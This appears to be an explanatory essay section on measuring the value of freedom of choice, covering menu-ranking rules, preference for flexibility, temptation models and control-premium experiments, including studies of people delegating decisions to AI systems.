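### The compromise method

The most recent proposal judges a menu by the variety of its options rather than their number. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value* (Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs, 2025) describes each option by its scores on several dimensions of a person's life, which for a job might be pay and free time. A menu covers every combination of scores that at least one of its options matches or beats on every dimension. A job with a pay score of 10 and a free-time score of 3 therefore covers a rectangle of 10 by 3. Hopping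 to work adds nothing to a menu that includes walking, because walking scores at least as well on every dimension.

The value of a menu A is then

Φ(A) = ∫ φ(v(a)) da, taken over all the combinations a that A covers.

Here v(a) is how much the person values a combination, and φ adjusts how much weight good combinations get compared with poor ones. If φ rises steeply, the result depends mostly on the best options, and if it rises slowly, the result depends more on how widely the menu spreads. Fayard and colleagues associate a steep φ with the instrumental value of freedom and a flatter one with its intrinsic value.

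Their worked example has three menus, and the value of each combination is the sum of its two scores. The table gives the results for three versions of φ.

| Menu | Value of best option | φ = √v | φ = v | φ = v² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One option: (10, 3) | 13 | 74.0 | 195 | 1,540 |
| Two options: (2, 10) and (5, 5) | 12 | 83.5 | 210 | 1,475.8 |
| Eight options: (1, 8), (2, 7) and so on to (8, 1) | 9 | 84.0 | 204 | 1,302 |

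Each menu ranks first under one version of φ, so the method can represent quite different attitudes to freedom, but it provides no basis for choosing between them. Fayard and colleagues leave the task of finding out a person's φ to future work.

The formula also probably does not isolate the intrinsic value of choosing. The menu with one option ranks first when φ = v², although a person with that menu has no choice. Even when φ = √v, that menu scores 74.0 for covering combinations that are worse than its only option and that nobody offered her. The formula measures how far a menu extends in every direction that matters to her, which is closer to opportunity than to choice.

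The method also has practical limits. Because it measures volume, an option that scores zero on any dimension adds nothing, however well it scores on the others. The general algorithm also computes an integral for every combination of the undominated options, so a menu with 20 of them would require more than a million integrals. A much faster algorithm exists for menus with only two dimensions.

### The same menus under each rule

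The last table ranks four film menus under the main rules. The letters are the films' initials, so TD is a choice between the thriller and the documentary. The viewer is tired tonight. Rules that use a single preference use the one the viewer has when tired, and rules that use a list also include the one the viewer has when alert.

The compromise method requires dimensions, so the table uses two, each film's value to a tired viewer and its value to an alert viewer. These values are the same as in the first film table, where the comedy has 10 and 5. If v is the sum of the two values and φ = v, the four menus score 634 (CTD), 565 (CD), 424 (TD) and 375 (C).

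| Rule | Ranking of the four menus |
|---|---|
| Counting | CTD ≻ CD ∼ TD ≻ C |
| Indirect utility | CTD ∼ CD ∼ C ≻ TD |
| Counting options that are best under some preference | CTD ∼ CD ∼ TD ≻ C |
| Counting essential options in the pooled menus | CTD ∼ CD ≻ C ∼ TD |
| Effective freedom | CTD ∼ CD, both above C and TD; no ranking of C against TD |
| Counting what a menu effectively offers | CTD ∼ CD ≻ TD ≻ C |
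| Quality first, then number | CTD ≻ CD ≻ C ≻ TD |
| Number first, then quality | CTD ≻ CD ≻ TD ≻ C |
| At least as good on both quality and number | CTD ≻ CD, both above C and TD; no ranking of C against TD |
| Equal weights on quality and number | CTD ≻ CD ≻ C ∼ TD |
| Compromise method, φ = v | CTD ≻ CD ≻ TD ≻ C |

No rule ranks any menu above the full one. The rules disagree most about how to rank the comedy alone against the thriller and the documentary together. Indirect utility and the quality-first rule rank the comedy higher because the viewer is tired tonight. Several others rank the pair higher, either because two is more than one or because an alert viewer would want something other than the comedy. Other rules rank the two menus equally or give no ranking.

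The rules also differ on whether the thriller adds anything to a menu that already has the comedy and the documentary. It adds nothing under indirect utility or any of the four rules that work from a list of preferences, since neither a tired nor an alert viewer would choose it. It does add something under rules that give separate weight to the number of options, because it is one more film. It also adds something under the compromise method, because a tired viewer likes it better than the documentary and an alert viewer likes it better than the comedy, so neither of the other films covers it.

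## Why can an option that is never taken be worth having?

The viewer in the film example decides which films to keep available before she knows whether she will be tired or alert in the evening. If she keeps the comedy and the documentary and turns out to be tired, she watches the comedy. The documentary she never watches was still worth keeping because she might have been alert, just as fire insurance is worth buying for a house that doesn't burn down. Economists call the wish to keep options open for this reason "preference for flexibility".

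In a discussion at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, the economist Tjalling Koopmans described a decision maker who gives up some satisfaction now "in order to leave open more doors in the future". A planner might build equipment that can make many kinds of goods, even though more specialised equipment would be cheaper if the planner already knew which goods to make. Koopmans had worked on this idea in *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962), but he said he had not got very far and thought it would be difficult to formalise.

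### Choosing a menu before knowing one's mood

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, showed how an option that is never taken can be worth having. In his model, a person first picks a menu, then learns her mood, and only then picks one item from the menu. She cares only about the item she ends up with.

As Barberà and colleagues present the theorem, her ranking of menus must be complete and transitive, and it must satisfy two axioms:

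- Monotonicity: a menu is at least as good as any part of it.
- Indifference independence: if adding the options in B to menu A makes no difference, it still makes none when A also has the options in C. In symbols, A ∼ A ∪ B implies A ∪ C ∼ A ∪ B ∪ C.

Indifference independence makes sense for someone who will pick only one film. If she gains nothing from having the thriller as an option alongside the comedy, she is never in a mood to prefer the thriller to the comedy. Offering her the documentary as well cannot create such a mood, so the thriller still adds nothing.

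Kreps proved that anyone whose ranking meets these conditions ranks menus as if she had a list S of possible moods and valued each menu A at

V(A) = the sum, over all moods s in S, of the highest U(x, s) among the options x in A.

Here U(x, s) is how much option x is worth to her in mood s, multiplied by how likely she thinks that mood is. Conversely, anyone who uses this formula satisfies the axioms. If there is only one mood, the sum has a single term, which is indirect utility.

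The comedy alone is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 to the viewer, where the first term is for tired evenings and the second for alert ones. Adding the thriller, which is worth 8 to her when she is alert, raises the value of the menu to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, because she can switch to it on alert evenings.

| Menu | Film when tired | Film when alert | Value of menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | Comedy | Comedy | 8 |
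| Thriller | Thriller | Thriller | 6.8 |
| Documentary | Documentary | Documentary | 6.4 |
| Comedy, thriller | Comedy | Thriller | 9.2 |
| Comedy, documentary | Comedy | Documentary | 10 |
| Thriller, documentary | Thriller | Documentary | 7.6 |
| All three | Comedy | Documentary | 10 |

Although the documentary is the worst film to have on its own, it is the best one to add to the comedy. There is a 0.4 probability that she will be alert and value it 5 more than the comedy, so adding it is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2. If she rated the films separately and kept the top two, she would keep the comedy and the thriller, which together are worth 0.8 less than the comedy and the documentary.

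Adding the thriller is worth 1.2 when she has only the comedy, but nothing when she has both the comedy and the documentary, because she would then not watch it in either mood. So in Kreps's model, an option can have value even if she might not take it, but not if she is certain not to.

The extra value also depends on her being able to wait. If she had to choose between the comedy and the documentary during the day, she would choose the comedy, and having both would be worth only 8.

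Someone who knows exactly what she will want may still need a second option if she can't count on getting the first. Barberà and colleagues give the example of a restaurant that may have run out of a dish by the time the guest arrives. Suppose the viewer is certain to be tired, but the comedy has a one-in-ten chance of not playing. The thriller is then worth 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 to her as a backup. Kreps's formula also covers this case if we treat an evening when the comedy won't play as a mood in which she values it at zero. A person's ranking of menus therefore cannot show whether she is unsure what she will want or what will be available.

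### Arrow's probabilities and Weisbrod's option value

The economist Kenneth Arrow used the same idea to measure freedom in "A Note on Freedom and Flexibility", a chapter in *Choice, welfare, and development* (Suzumura, 1995), a volume in honour of Sen. As Foster describes it, Arrow starts with the utility functions a person might turn out to have, gives each a probability, and values a menu at the expected utility of its best option. The calculation for the films follows this method.

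Probabilities let us compare menus that effective freedom leaves unranked. The comedy alone is worth 8 to the viewer, and the choice between the thriller and the documentary is worth 7.6, so she is slightly better off with the comedy. But this ranking depends on the probabilities. If she were equally likely to be tired or alert, the comedy would be worth 7.5 and the choice between the other two films would be worth 8.

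Foster notes that Arrow's method gives the same ranking as indirect utility when one utility function is certain, and that it can also reproduce the counting rule. Suppose a viewer values her favourite of three films at 3, the next at 2 and the last at 1, and all six orderings are equally likely. Any single film is then worth 2 on average, any two are worth about 2.67, and all three are worth 3. The method therefore ranks menus by size, as the counting rule does, though each further film adds less value than the one before.

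Arrow himself was cautious about this approach. In *Freedom and Social Choice* (2006), he wrote that he would "mildly support" interpreting freedom as flexibility.

Foster also compares preference for flexibility to "option value", a notion from the economist Burton Weisbrod's 1964 work. Option value is what a person would pay to be able to have something later, whether or not she ends up using it. Someone who may never visit a national park can still have a reason to help keep it open. For the viewer who already has the comedy, the option value of the documentary is 2, so she would be right to pay up to 2 for it during the day, even though she will probably not watch it.

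### Working backwards from menus to moods

Kreps's theorem is about how a person behaves, and it doesn't require her to have a list of moods in her head. Nehring and Puppe (1999), in *On the multi-preference approach to evaluating opportunities*, built on his proof to show that a list of preferences can describe judgments about freedom. Comparing each menu with larger menus that contain it is enough to recover such a list.

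Suppose an observer knows which additions to a selection of films the viewer would welcome, but nothing about her moods. She would gain from adding the thriller to the comedy, so in some mood she must prefer the thriller to the comedy. She would gain nothing from adding the thriller to the comedy and the documentary, so in that same mood the documentary must be at least as good as the thriller. If she is never indifferent between two films, then in that mood she ranks the documentary first, the thriller second and the comedy third. The same reasoning, starting from the documentary instead of the comedy, gives a mood with the opposite ranking, so the observer can infer both her alert and her tired preferences.

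However, the observer can't tell whether these are her only moods. She might also have one in which she ranks the comedy first, the documentary second and the thriller last, and she would still welcome the same additions. One of Nehring and Puppe's constructions gives this viewer four preferences: the two she has, and two more that rank the thriller last.

The ranking also does not show why a preference is on the list. She may include it because she thinks she might come to have it. Nehring and Puppe point out that she may also include it because she considers it reasonable, even if she is certain she will never have it. They consider this second reading important for justifying the intrinsic value of opportunities.

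To help tell the two readings apart, Nehring and Puppe consider compromises between preferences. If it is reasonable to prefer the comedy to the documentary, and also reasonable to prefer the documentary, it should be reasonable to be indifferent. But someone can be unsure which of the two she will prefer and still be certain that she won't be indifferent. They prove that a ranking fits some list that includes all such compromises exactly when it meets a further condition. If losing either one of two options alone would leave her no worse off, losing both must also leave her no worse off, unless she is indifferent between them under every preference on the list.

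A viewer who is content with any two of three films, but not with only one, breaks this condition because she can spare any one film but not two. Her ranking does not fit a list of reasonable preferences that includes the compromises. The viewer in the main example meets the condition, although she wants both films only because she doesn't know her mood. So a ranking that breaks the condition is evidence against the second reading, but one that meets it could still fit the first.

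### Pinning down the moods

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, asked which future tastes a person really has in mind. They were interested in people who know that something unexpected may happen but can't say what. Such a person may still act as if she had a list of the tastes she could end up with. It is hard to take that list literally if many quite different lists explain her behaviour equally well.

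They illustrate the problem with someone who simply prefers longer menus. Applied to the films, their example gives two lists of three equally likely moods:

| Film | First list: value in moods 1, 2 and 3 | Second list: value in moods 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Thriller | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Documentary | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

A menu's worth is the sum of its best film's value in each mood. On the first list, any single film is worth 4, any pair 5 and all three 6. On the second, the totals are 3, 5 and 6. Both lists rank menus by the number of films, but they have no mood in common. She is indifferent between two of the films in every mood on the first list, but in none on the second.

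Dekel and colleagues solved this by also asking how the person ranks menus that contain gambles. Suppose she can have either the comedy or a coin toss between the thriller and the documentary, and is then also offered a coin toss between the comedy and the thriller. With the first list, the menu is worth 5 with or without the new coin toss. With the second list, adding it raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5, because in mood 2 it is worth 1.5 to her and the other two options are worth only 1 each.

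They proved that the answers to questions like this determine an essentially unique list of moods, as long as the person judges gambles by their expected utility in every mood. Besides some technical conditions, the main requirement is that being allowed to pick among a menu's items at random makes her neither better nor worse off.

We still can't tell from the viewer's ranking of menus how likely each mood is. Suppose her chance of being alert were 0.2 instead of 0.4, and her chance of being tired 0.8 instead of 0.6. If every film were also worth twice as much to her when alert and three-quarters as much when tired, each product of chance and value would stay the same, and so would her ranking. The same ranking therefore fits a viewer who is often alert or one who is seldom alert but cares a great deal about the film when she is.

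Sadowski's *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (2009) approached this problem by letting the person's choice of menu depend on information she receives, such as news of a late meeting. The economists Ahn and Sarver used both her choice of menu and what she later picks from it. If she watches the documentary on 40 percent of the evenings when both it and the comedy are on her menu, her chance of being alert is 0.4. Combining the two choices also makes it possible to detect moods she did not foresee when she picked the menu.

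### When an extra option makes a menu worse

All of this assumes that an extra option never does harm. In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), Gul and Pesendorfer drop that assumption. They imagine someone who decides in the morning where to have lunch. She wants to eat a vegetarian dish but knows she will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. She may therefore prefer a vegetarian restaurant to one that serves both, even if she would order the vegetarian dish at either.

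Gul and Pesendorfer value a menu A at

U(A) = the highest u(x) + v(x) among the options x in A, minus the highest v(y) among the options y in A.

Here u is how much she values a meal when she can commit to it in advance, and v is how tempting it is at lunchtime. She orders the meal with the highest u + v. The utility she loses by exercising self-control is the difference in v between the most tempting meal on the menu and the one she orders.

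Suppose that u is 10 for the vegetarian dish and 4 for the hamburger, while v is 1 for the vegetarian dish and 5 for the hamburger. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 11 − 1 = 10, and a menu with only the hamburger is worth 9 − 5 = 4. If both are available, she orders the vegetarian dish, because its total of 11 is higher than the hamburger's 9, but the menu is worth only 11 − 5 = 6. Adding the hamburger therefore lowers the menu's value from 10 to 6, even though she doesn't eat it.

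If the craving were stronger, with a v of 8 for the hamburger, she would give in. The hamburger's total would then be 12, and a menu with both meals would be worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as a menu with only the hamburger.

Gul and Pesendorfer replace Kreps's monotonicity with an axiom called set betweenness: if A is at least as good as B, then A ∪ B is no better than A and no worse than B. Combining two menus can therefore never make a person better off than she would be with the better one, whereas in Kreps's model it can never make her worse off. Someone who satisfies both conditions must be indifferent between A and A ∪ B whenever A is at least as good as B, as in the standard indirect utility model. The two models depart from that standard in opposite directions, and neither can describe a person who wants flexibility on some occasions and commitment on others.

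Dekel and colleagues allow for both in their 2001 model, since a person can have some moods in which more options help her and others in which they hurt. They also describe a case that set betweenness excludes. Someone wants to eat a healthy snack but doesn't know whether she will crave something sweet or salty. Suppose the healthy snack is worth 10 to her, each craving is equally likely, and resisting a craved snack lowers that value by 4. If the menu has the healthy snack and only one of the others, she has to resist temptation half the time, so the menu is worth 8. If it has all three, she always has to resist, so it is worth 6, less than either smaller menu. The same three economists later argued in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009) that set betweenness is too narrow an account of temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer had acknowledged that temptation could break their axiom, and said they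 ruled out such cases to stay close to the standard model.

### If later tastes were certain

The value of flexibility depends on doubt. For the viewer who already has the comedy, the documentary is worth 5p, where p is the probability that she will be alert. It is worth 2 when p is 0.4, 0.5 when p is 0.1, and nothing when she is certain to be tired. (An imperfect prediction of her mood, such as a recommender might make, would leave some of this value in place.)

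Intrinsic value does not depend on this doubt, because someone who likes making her own choices could want both films even if she knew she would watch the comedy. Kreps's model cannot identify such a person while there is doubt about her tastes. If she likes choosing so much that she always prefers the longer menu, her ranking satisfies his axioms, and the formula represents her as someone unsure what she will want.

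If she would still pay to have the documentary available after an experimenter has ruled out doubts about her mood and about whether the comedy will play, intrinsic value becomes a plausible explanation. If she would pay nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because an option can still tempt her when nothing is uncertain. The woman at lunch, for example, knows all morning exactly what she will crave. A person could enjoy having the choice and dislike having to resist one of the options, and if the two feelings were equally strong, she would seem not to care about the choice.

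## What will people give up to make a choice themselves?

A flatmate might offer the viewer a little money to let him pick her film tonight from the same three films. If she accepts, all three films are still available, but she gives up the decision right, the authority to make a given choice. The control premium is the money or expected gain that a person gives up to keep a decision right. Economists and psychologists have measured it by giving people chances to hand over a decision and recording what they give up to keep it. Their experiments mostly hold the options fixed and change who picks among them, so they concern the process aspect of freedom, not how many options people want.

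We can learn little from the viewer's refusal of the money alone, because she may be keeping the choice for its instrumental value. Her flatmate may always pick documentaries, or she may think she is the better judge of what she will enjoy. Evidence from everyday life has the same problem. Some self-employed people earn less than they could as employees, and economists have suggested that they value being their own boss. But Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023) point out in *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy* that an unexplained gap in pay could also come from something researchers measured badly or left out.

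To find the intrinsic value of choice, an experimenter has to work out how much keeping the decision is worth to someone who cares only about the result, then see whether people will give up more than that to keep it.

### Asking people how good they think they are

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, let participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and separately asked how likely they thought each was to be right. If someone gives herself a 60 percent chance and her partner a 70 percent chance, betting on herself costs her a seventh of her expected winnings. Participants would have maximized their expected winnings, given their stated beliefs, by betting on themselves in 56.4 percent of cases, but they did so in 64.9 percent. The average participant was willing to sacrifice between 8 and 15 percent of her expected earnings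 from the bets to stay in control.

Overconfidence cannot explain this gap, because the 56.4 percent figure already accounts for any inflated beliefs that people reported. But the method depends on people reporting what they really think. Someone who feels sure of her answer but modestly reports a 60 percent chance of being right will seem to be paying for control. People may also enjoy backing their own knowledge, which is not quite the same as wanting to decide.

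Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, had 50 participants repeatedly pick one of two coloured shapes, to win £10 in some rounds and to avoid losing £10 in others. The outcomes were random, so skill could not help, and participants were right half the time on average. After 120 practice rounds, they could hand each further choice to an adviser, which they knew was a computer algorithm. The screen showed the adviser's success rate and fee.

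Delegating to the adviser was the better option in half of the rounds, but participants did so in only about 29 percent. They chose for themselves in nearly half of the rounds where delegating was better, and delegated in only about 5 percent of the rounds where it was not. Averaged over all their choices, this cost them about £0.70 a round.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues then estimated how good an adviser had to be before participants were as likely to delegate as not. When participants were playing for gains, the adviser's expected value had to be £8.15, although their own guesses were worth only £5. An adviser that charged nothing would have to be right about four times in five to be worth that much. Participants thought they guessed correctly 57 percent of the time on average, slightly better than chance. Allowing for this reduced the control premium to £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for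 losses. The results for gains and losses did not differ significantly, although one might have expected people to delegate more readily when they could lose money, since they would then have less to regret.

Confidence may still explain part of this premium. Participants saw each pair of shapes before deciding whether to delegate, and the experimenters had asked them to look for rules that made some shapes better. A participant who thought she was right 57 percent of the time overall may still have felt sure about a particular pair. Participants estimated their overall accuracy only once, at the end, so their estimates could not show this.

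Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also argue that people knew they were losing money. Participants' estimates of how often they had made the right decision about delegating were accurate on average. Across individuals, though, the correlation between estimated and actual accuracy was only 0.38 for losses and 0.27 for gains, so many participants may have had only a rough idea of what control was costing them.

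### Putting a price on what people accept

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) found the point at which each person was indifferent between deciding and delegating, rather than asking people about their beliefs. They then compared what each option was worth to that person.

In each game, a "principal" can run a project herself or let an "agent" run it. Whoever runs it picks one of two versions and chooses an effort level, which is also the percentage chance of success. In one of the ten games, a success pays the principal 220 points if she picked her favourite version and 190 if the agent picked his. A failure pays her 100. An effort level of e costs e²/100 points, which only the person running the project pays.

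Suppose a principal would choose an effort of 60, which costs 36 points. If she runs the project herself, she earns an average of 0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 100 − 36 = 136 points. An agent who chooses an effort of 40 would earn her the same average, 0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100 = 136 points. If she cares only about her average earnings, she should therefore delegate to any agent who would choose an effort of at least 40.

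Each principal named a minimum effort without seeing what effort her agent had chosen, and the agent received the right to decide only if his effort reached that minimum. If our principal names 60, delegating to an agent who chose exactly 60 would earn her 154 points on average, 18 more than she expects from keeping control. Those 18 points look like a control premium, but they could also reflect how she feels about risk or about the agent's earnings.

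To rule this out, Bartling and colleagues turned each principal's own decisions into lotteries and showed them to her later, without explaining where they came from. For our principal, keeping control becomes a 60 percent chance of 184 points and a 40 percent chance of 64. Delegating becomes a 60 percent chance of 190 and a 40 percent chance of 100. Each lottery also pays another participant what the agent would have earned. The principal states the smallest sure payment she would take instead of each lottery. Her feelings about risk and about other people's earnings affect these answers as they affected her decisions in the game, but no decision right is at stake. She was indifferent between keeping control and delegating during the game, so if she now values the delegation lottery more, the difference measures what control was worth to her.

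The 69 principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7 percent more than the control lotteries on average. The difference was positive for 83 percent of them and negative for 16 percent. It was also positive on average in each of the ten games. When Bartling and colleagues doubled all the payoffs, the difference roughly doubled too, so people were not just adding a small fixed amount for the pleasure of deciding, and the premium might still matter when much more is at stake.

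### Choosing between equally good options

Freundt and colleagues use a two-step approach that is simpler for participants. They offer a choice between two options that a person likes equally, so that nobody could choose badly for her.

In the first step, a participant makes ten choices between two lotteries. In every choice, lottery A pays 1,600 points with a probability of 75 percent and 600 points otherwise. Lottery B pays either 600 points or a larger prize, with equal probability, and the prize changes from one choice to the next. One participant took B whenever the prize was at least 2,200 points and A whenever it was 2,180 or less. Freundt and colleagues therefore set her prize at 2,190. Lottery B is then worth 1,395 points on average and A 1,350, and for her the extra 45 points just make up for B's greater risk.

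In the second step, she learns that one of these two lotteries will determine her payment, and that either she or an anonymous participant will pick it. The other person receives a fixed sum either way. She makes ten choices between "I choose" and "I delegate". In some, choosing for herself costs her up to 600 points, and in others it earns her up to 600. If she would choose at a price of 60 but delegate at a price of 80, her control premium is about 70 points.

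Someone who cares only about results has no reason to pay to choose between the two lotteries, because she likes them equally. Being unable to predict which one the other person will pick should not change this. A positive price therefore suggests that she values choosing for its own sake, and a negative one that she would rather not choose.

Freundt and colleagues ran this experiment online with 1,422 people, not counting 370 whose choices did not reveal a usable point of indifference. They repeated it with students in a Swiss laboratory. In another online experiment, they replaced the other person with a coin toss. The table shows the results, with prices in points.

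| | Person would choose (online) | Person would choose (laboratory) | Coin would choose (online) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,422 | 123 | 195 |
| Mean price | 67 | 43 | 33 |
| Median price | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 45.5% | 46.7% |
| Price of zero | 19.1% | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| Would pay not to choose | 27.1% | 22.8% | 31.3% |

In the main experiment, the right to choose was worth an average of 5.2 percent of the lotteries' expected utility. But at least half of the participants would pay no more than 12 points, less than 1 percent of what lottery A is worth, while a smaller number would pay a lot. Thirty participants accepted every price they saw. Excluding people with extreme answers at either end lowers the mean from 67 points to 58, so those people do not account for most of it.

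The method works only if the participant values the two lotteries equally. If the first step misses her point of indifference, one lottery is slightly better for her and she has an ordinary reason to want to choose. Freundt and colleagues estimated that this could add around 1 percent of the lotteries' value to the premium for people who were at least moderately consistent in the first step. The most consistent half of the sample had an average premium of 5.3 percent, almost the same as everyone else's. Errors of this kind therefore explain only a small part of the result.

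More than a quarter of the participants would pay to avoid choosing. This is close to the 29 percent who paid to let a coin decide between two lotteries in an earlier experiment by the economists Agranov and Ortoleva. Freundt and colleagues suggest that some of these people like to randomise when two options are nearly equal. As evidence, they found that negative prices were most common, at 34 percent, among people who had wavered slightly near their point of indifference in the first step. The journal version, *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), mentions the people who would pay to avoid choosing in both its title and its abstract.

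It is hard to predict who will give something up to make a choice themselves. Men had a premium about 33 points higher than others, but age, income and education made little difference. The premium was also unrelated to scores on several standard questionnaires about how free and in control people feel. Feeling free is different from wanting to decide, which may explain why the two were unrelated.

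In *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, Freundt and Herz looked for the same preference in the general populations of nine countries. They found it widespread, but with stark differences between countries. Within each country, it was stronger among people who value self-reliance and personal identity.

Freundt and colleagues' estimate is probably the cleanest, but it comes from a choice between two equally attractive lotteries, which takes no thought and expresses nothing about the person choosing. If choosing matters because it exercises a person's abilities or shapes their life, the experiment mostly leaves those reasons out, and choosing one's own career could be worth a much larger share of what is at stake.

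### Does it matter who would decide instead?

A person may want to make a decision herself, or she may only want to stop somebody else from making it. The coin treatment suggests that people have both motives. When a coin replaced the other person, the average premium fell from 67 points to 33, so about half of it seems to have come from not wanting another person to decide.

The remaining 33 points are harder to interpret. Someone who tosses a coin has arguably still made her own choice, namely to randomise. If so, she loses no autonomy by delegating to the coin and must have some other reason for paying to avoid it. Among the most consistent participants, the average price was only 15 points and not significantly different from zero. The two treatments also differ in that a coin has known odds, while nobody knows how a stranger will choose. Some people may dislike that uncertainty even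 when both lotteries suit them equally well.

Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated the motives further by repeating the experiment of Bartling and colleagues in France and Japan with different agents. They distinguished three reasons for wanting control:

- Independence is not wanting another person's decision to affect oneself.
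- Power is wanting to affect what another person gets, or to decide for him.
- Self-reliance is wanting to carry out one's own decision.

Some principals faced a human agent, so all three motives could play a part. Others faced a computer program that represented no other person, so only self-reliance could matter because there was nobody to be independent of or have power over. A third group faced a program that made decisions for a human who had no say. These principals could still have power over that person, but no human agent's decision could affect them. Subtracting one group's control premium from another's gives an estimate for each motive. For example, the estimate for independence is the premium against a human agent minus the premium against a program acting for a human.

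The table shows the estimates in points, from 274 principals. The last row adds them up to give the premium against a human agent.

| Motive | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| Power | 5.9 | −9.5 |
| Independence | −1.1 | −12.1 |
| All three | 41.3 | 19.3 |

Self-reliance was the only motive with a clearly positive effect. The negative figures for Japan were only weakly significant. Ferreira and colleagues were surprised, because they had expected all three motives to matter. But the evidence against power fits what Bartling and colleagues had found. Their principals valued control least in the games where their interests conflicted most with the agent's, which is where people who wanted power over an opponent should have valued it most.

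The results on independence are less settled. Ferreira and colleagues note that the economists Neri and Rommeswinkel found, using a different design, that independence mattered and power did not. The coin treatment also seems to support independence, since people paid twice as much to avoid leaving a decision to a person as to avoid leaving it to a coin.

The designs may measure different things. Principals in the delegation game choose a version of the project and an effort level before they know whether they will get to use them. They may become attached to that plan regardless of who would decide instead, whereas participants in the lottery experiment have no such plan.

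The delegation game could also exaggerate self-reliance. It relies on principals naming the lowest effort they would accept, but some may ask for more out of caution, much as a seller starts with a high price. This would make them seem to value control more than they do, and the effect would be just as large when the agent was a computer program. Ferreira and colleagues checked their results against several other explanations, but acknowledge that the game is abstract and demands a lot of reasoning.

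### Handing decisions to an AI

People deciding whether to delegate to an AI system often don't know how good it is. Their reluctance can therefore come from a wish for control, from distrust or from both.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a bargaining game. Groups of three people traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them. The 243 participants played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model. An "adviser" suggested a move that the player could accept or change. A "coach" commented on a move that the player had drafted. A "delegate" made the move for the player, who could not veto it. Players could also ignore the AI and make any move themselves.

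When Zhu and colleagues asked players which kind of help they would want in another game, 44 percent picked the adviser, 19 percent the delegate and 15 percent the coach, while 21 percent wanted none. But groups did best with the delegate. Groups without AI achieved about 54 percent of the possible gains from trade. Access to the delegate was associated with 8 percentage points more, compared with 3 for the coach and 1 for the adviser. Part of the gap arose because players with an adviser often ignored its suggestions or changed them, usually towards smaller and more cautious trades. The evidence for the delegate's advantage is only suggestive, because the advantage was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for making three comparisons.

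These figures may not show a control premium, with people giving up money to stay in charge, because the instructions deliberately did not reveal how well the AI played. For a player who is unsure about that, the adviser is the sensible choice even if she cares only about results, since she can accept every suggestion if the advice turns out to be good and ignore it if it is bad. Her choice would then reflect a preference for flexibility, which takes only some time and attention.

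It is also unclear whether people who refused to delegate gave anything up. In games with the delegate, players who never used it to make an offer earned slightly more than those who did. Good bargainers may have been more likely to play for themselves, so this does not show that delegating was a mistake. The 8 points are the group's gain, but a player deciding whether to delegate may think only of her own earnings.

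People's use of the adviser and the delegate also differed less than their stated preferences. They used the adviser for 55 percent of their offers. When the delegate was the only AI help available, they let it make 49 percent of their offers.

Players' reasons were also mixed. One who preferred the adviser wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." Another, who wanted no AI at all, had an instrumental reason. This player wrote, "I don't trust AI bots," and expected to make better decisions alone. A third was happy for someone else to decide. Zhu and colleagues think the best explanation for the overall pattern is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms that tends to weaken when people can change the output.

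### Which tasks would people hand over?

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked about a much wider range of decisions. Between April and July 2026, they surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. They gave each person nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and asked how much of each task the person would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. The table shows the average answers, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task).

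| Area | Average share people would hand over |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

Most averages are close to the middle of the scale. Across all areas, people wanted to hand over the entire task in 15 percent of cases and none of it in 16 percent. For mental health and emotional support, the share who wanted no AI was 32 percent.

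Averages can also hide disagreement. Personal finance ranks in the middle, but 17 percent would hand over a financial task completely and 19 percent would hand over none of it.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked how much people trusted the AI with each task, and how much they worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI could do it. With other factors held constant, one more point of trust on a five-point scale went with an increase of 0.47 in how much people would hand over, and one more point of worry about fulfilment went with a decrease of 0.08. The effect of worry is much smaller, but it shows that people who trust an AI equally can still differ in how much they want to do for themselves. Concern about privacy had no separate effect.

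People can worry about losing fulfilment without wanting control. Someone may enjoy cooking and not mind who picks the recipe. People's descriptions of the help they wanted are better evidence of how they feel about decisions. In about a quarter of them, people wanted the AI both to assist them and to do at least part of the task itself. One person would let it find a time for an appointment but wanted it to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues see this as a typical wish to delegate the work but keep authority over the important decisions. People explicitly asked for approval, review or a final say in only 9 percent of the descriptions, but the question did not prompt them to, so more may have wanted it.

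These answers are about imagined situations, and 62 percent of the sample had a positive view of AI. They are a better guide to which tasks people would rather keep than to what they would give up to keep them.

### Control or distrust?

The evidence suggests that people keep decisions for reasons beyond distrust of the alternative, because many keep them even when they know how it would perform. Participants who picked shapes could see each algorithm's success rate, and many still turned down algorithms that would have earned them more. The French and Japanese principals knew the rule the computer program followed, and still demanded more from it than they expected to earn by deciding themselves. A fair coin leaves even less to distrust, yet nearly half of the participants in the coin treatment would pay to keep it from making the choice.

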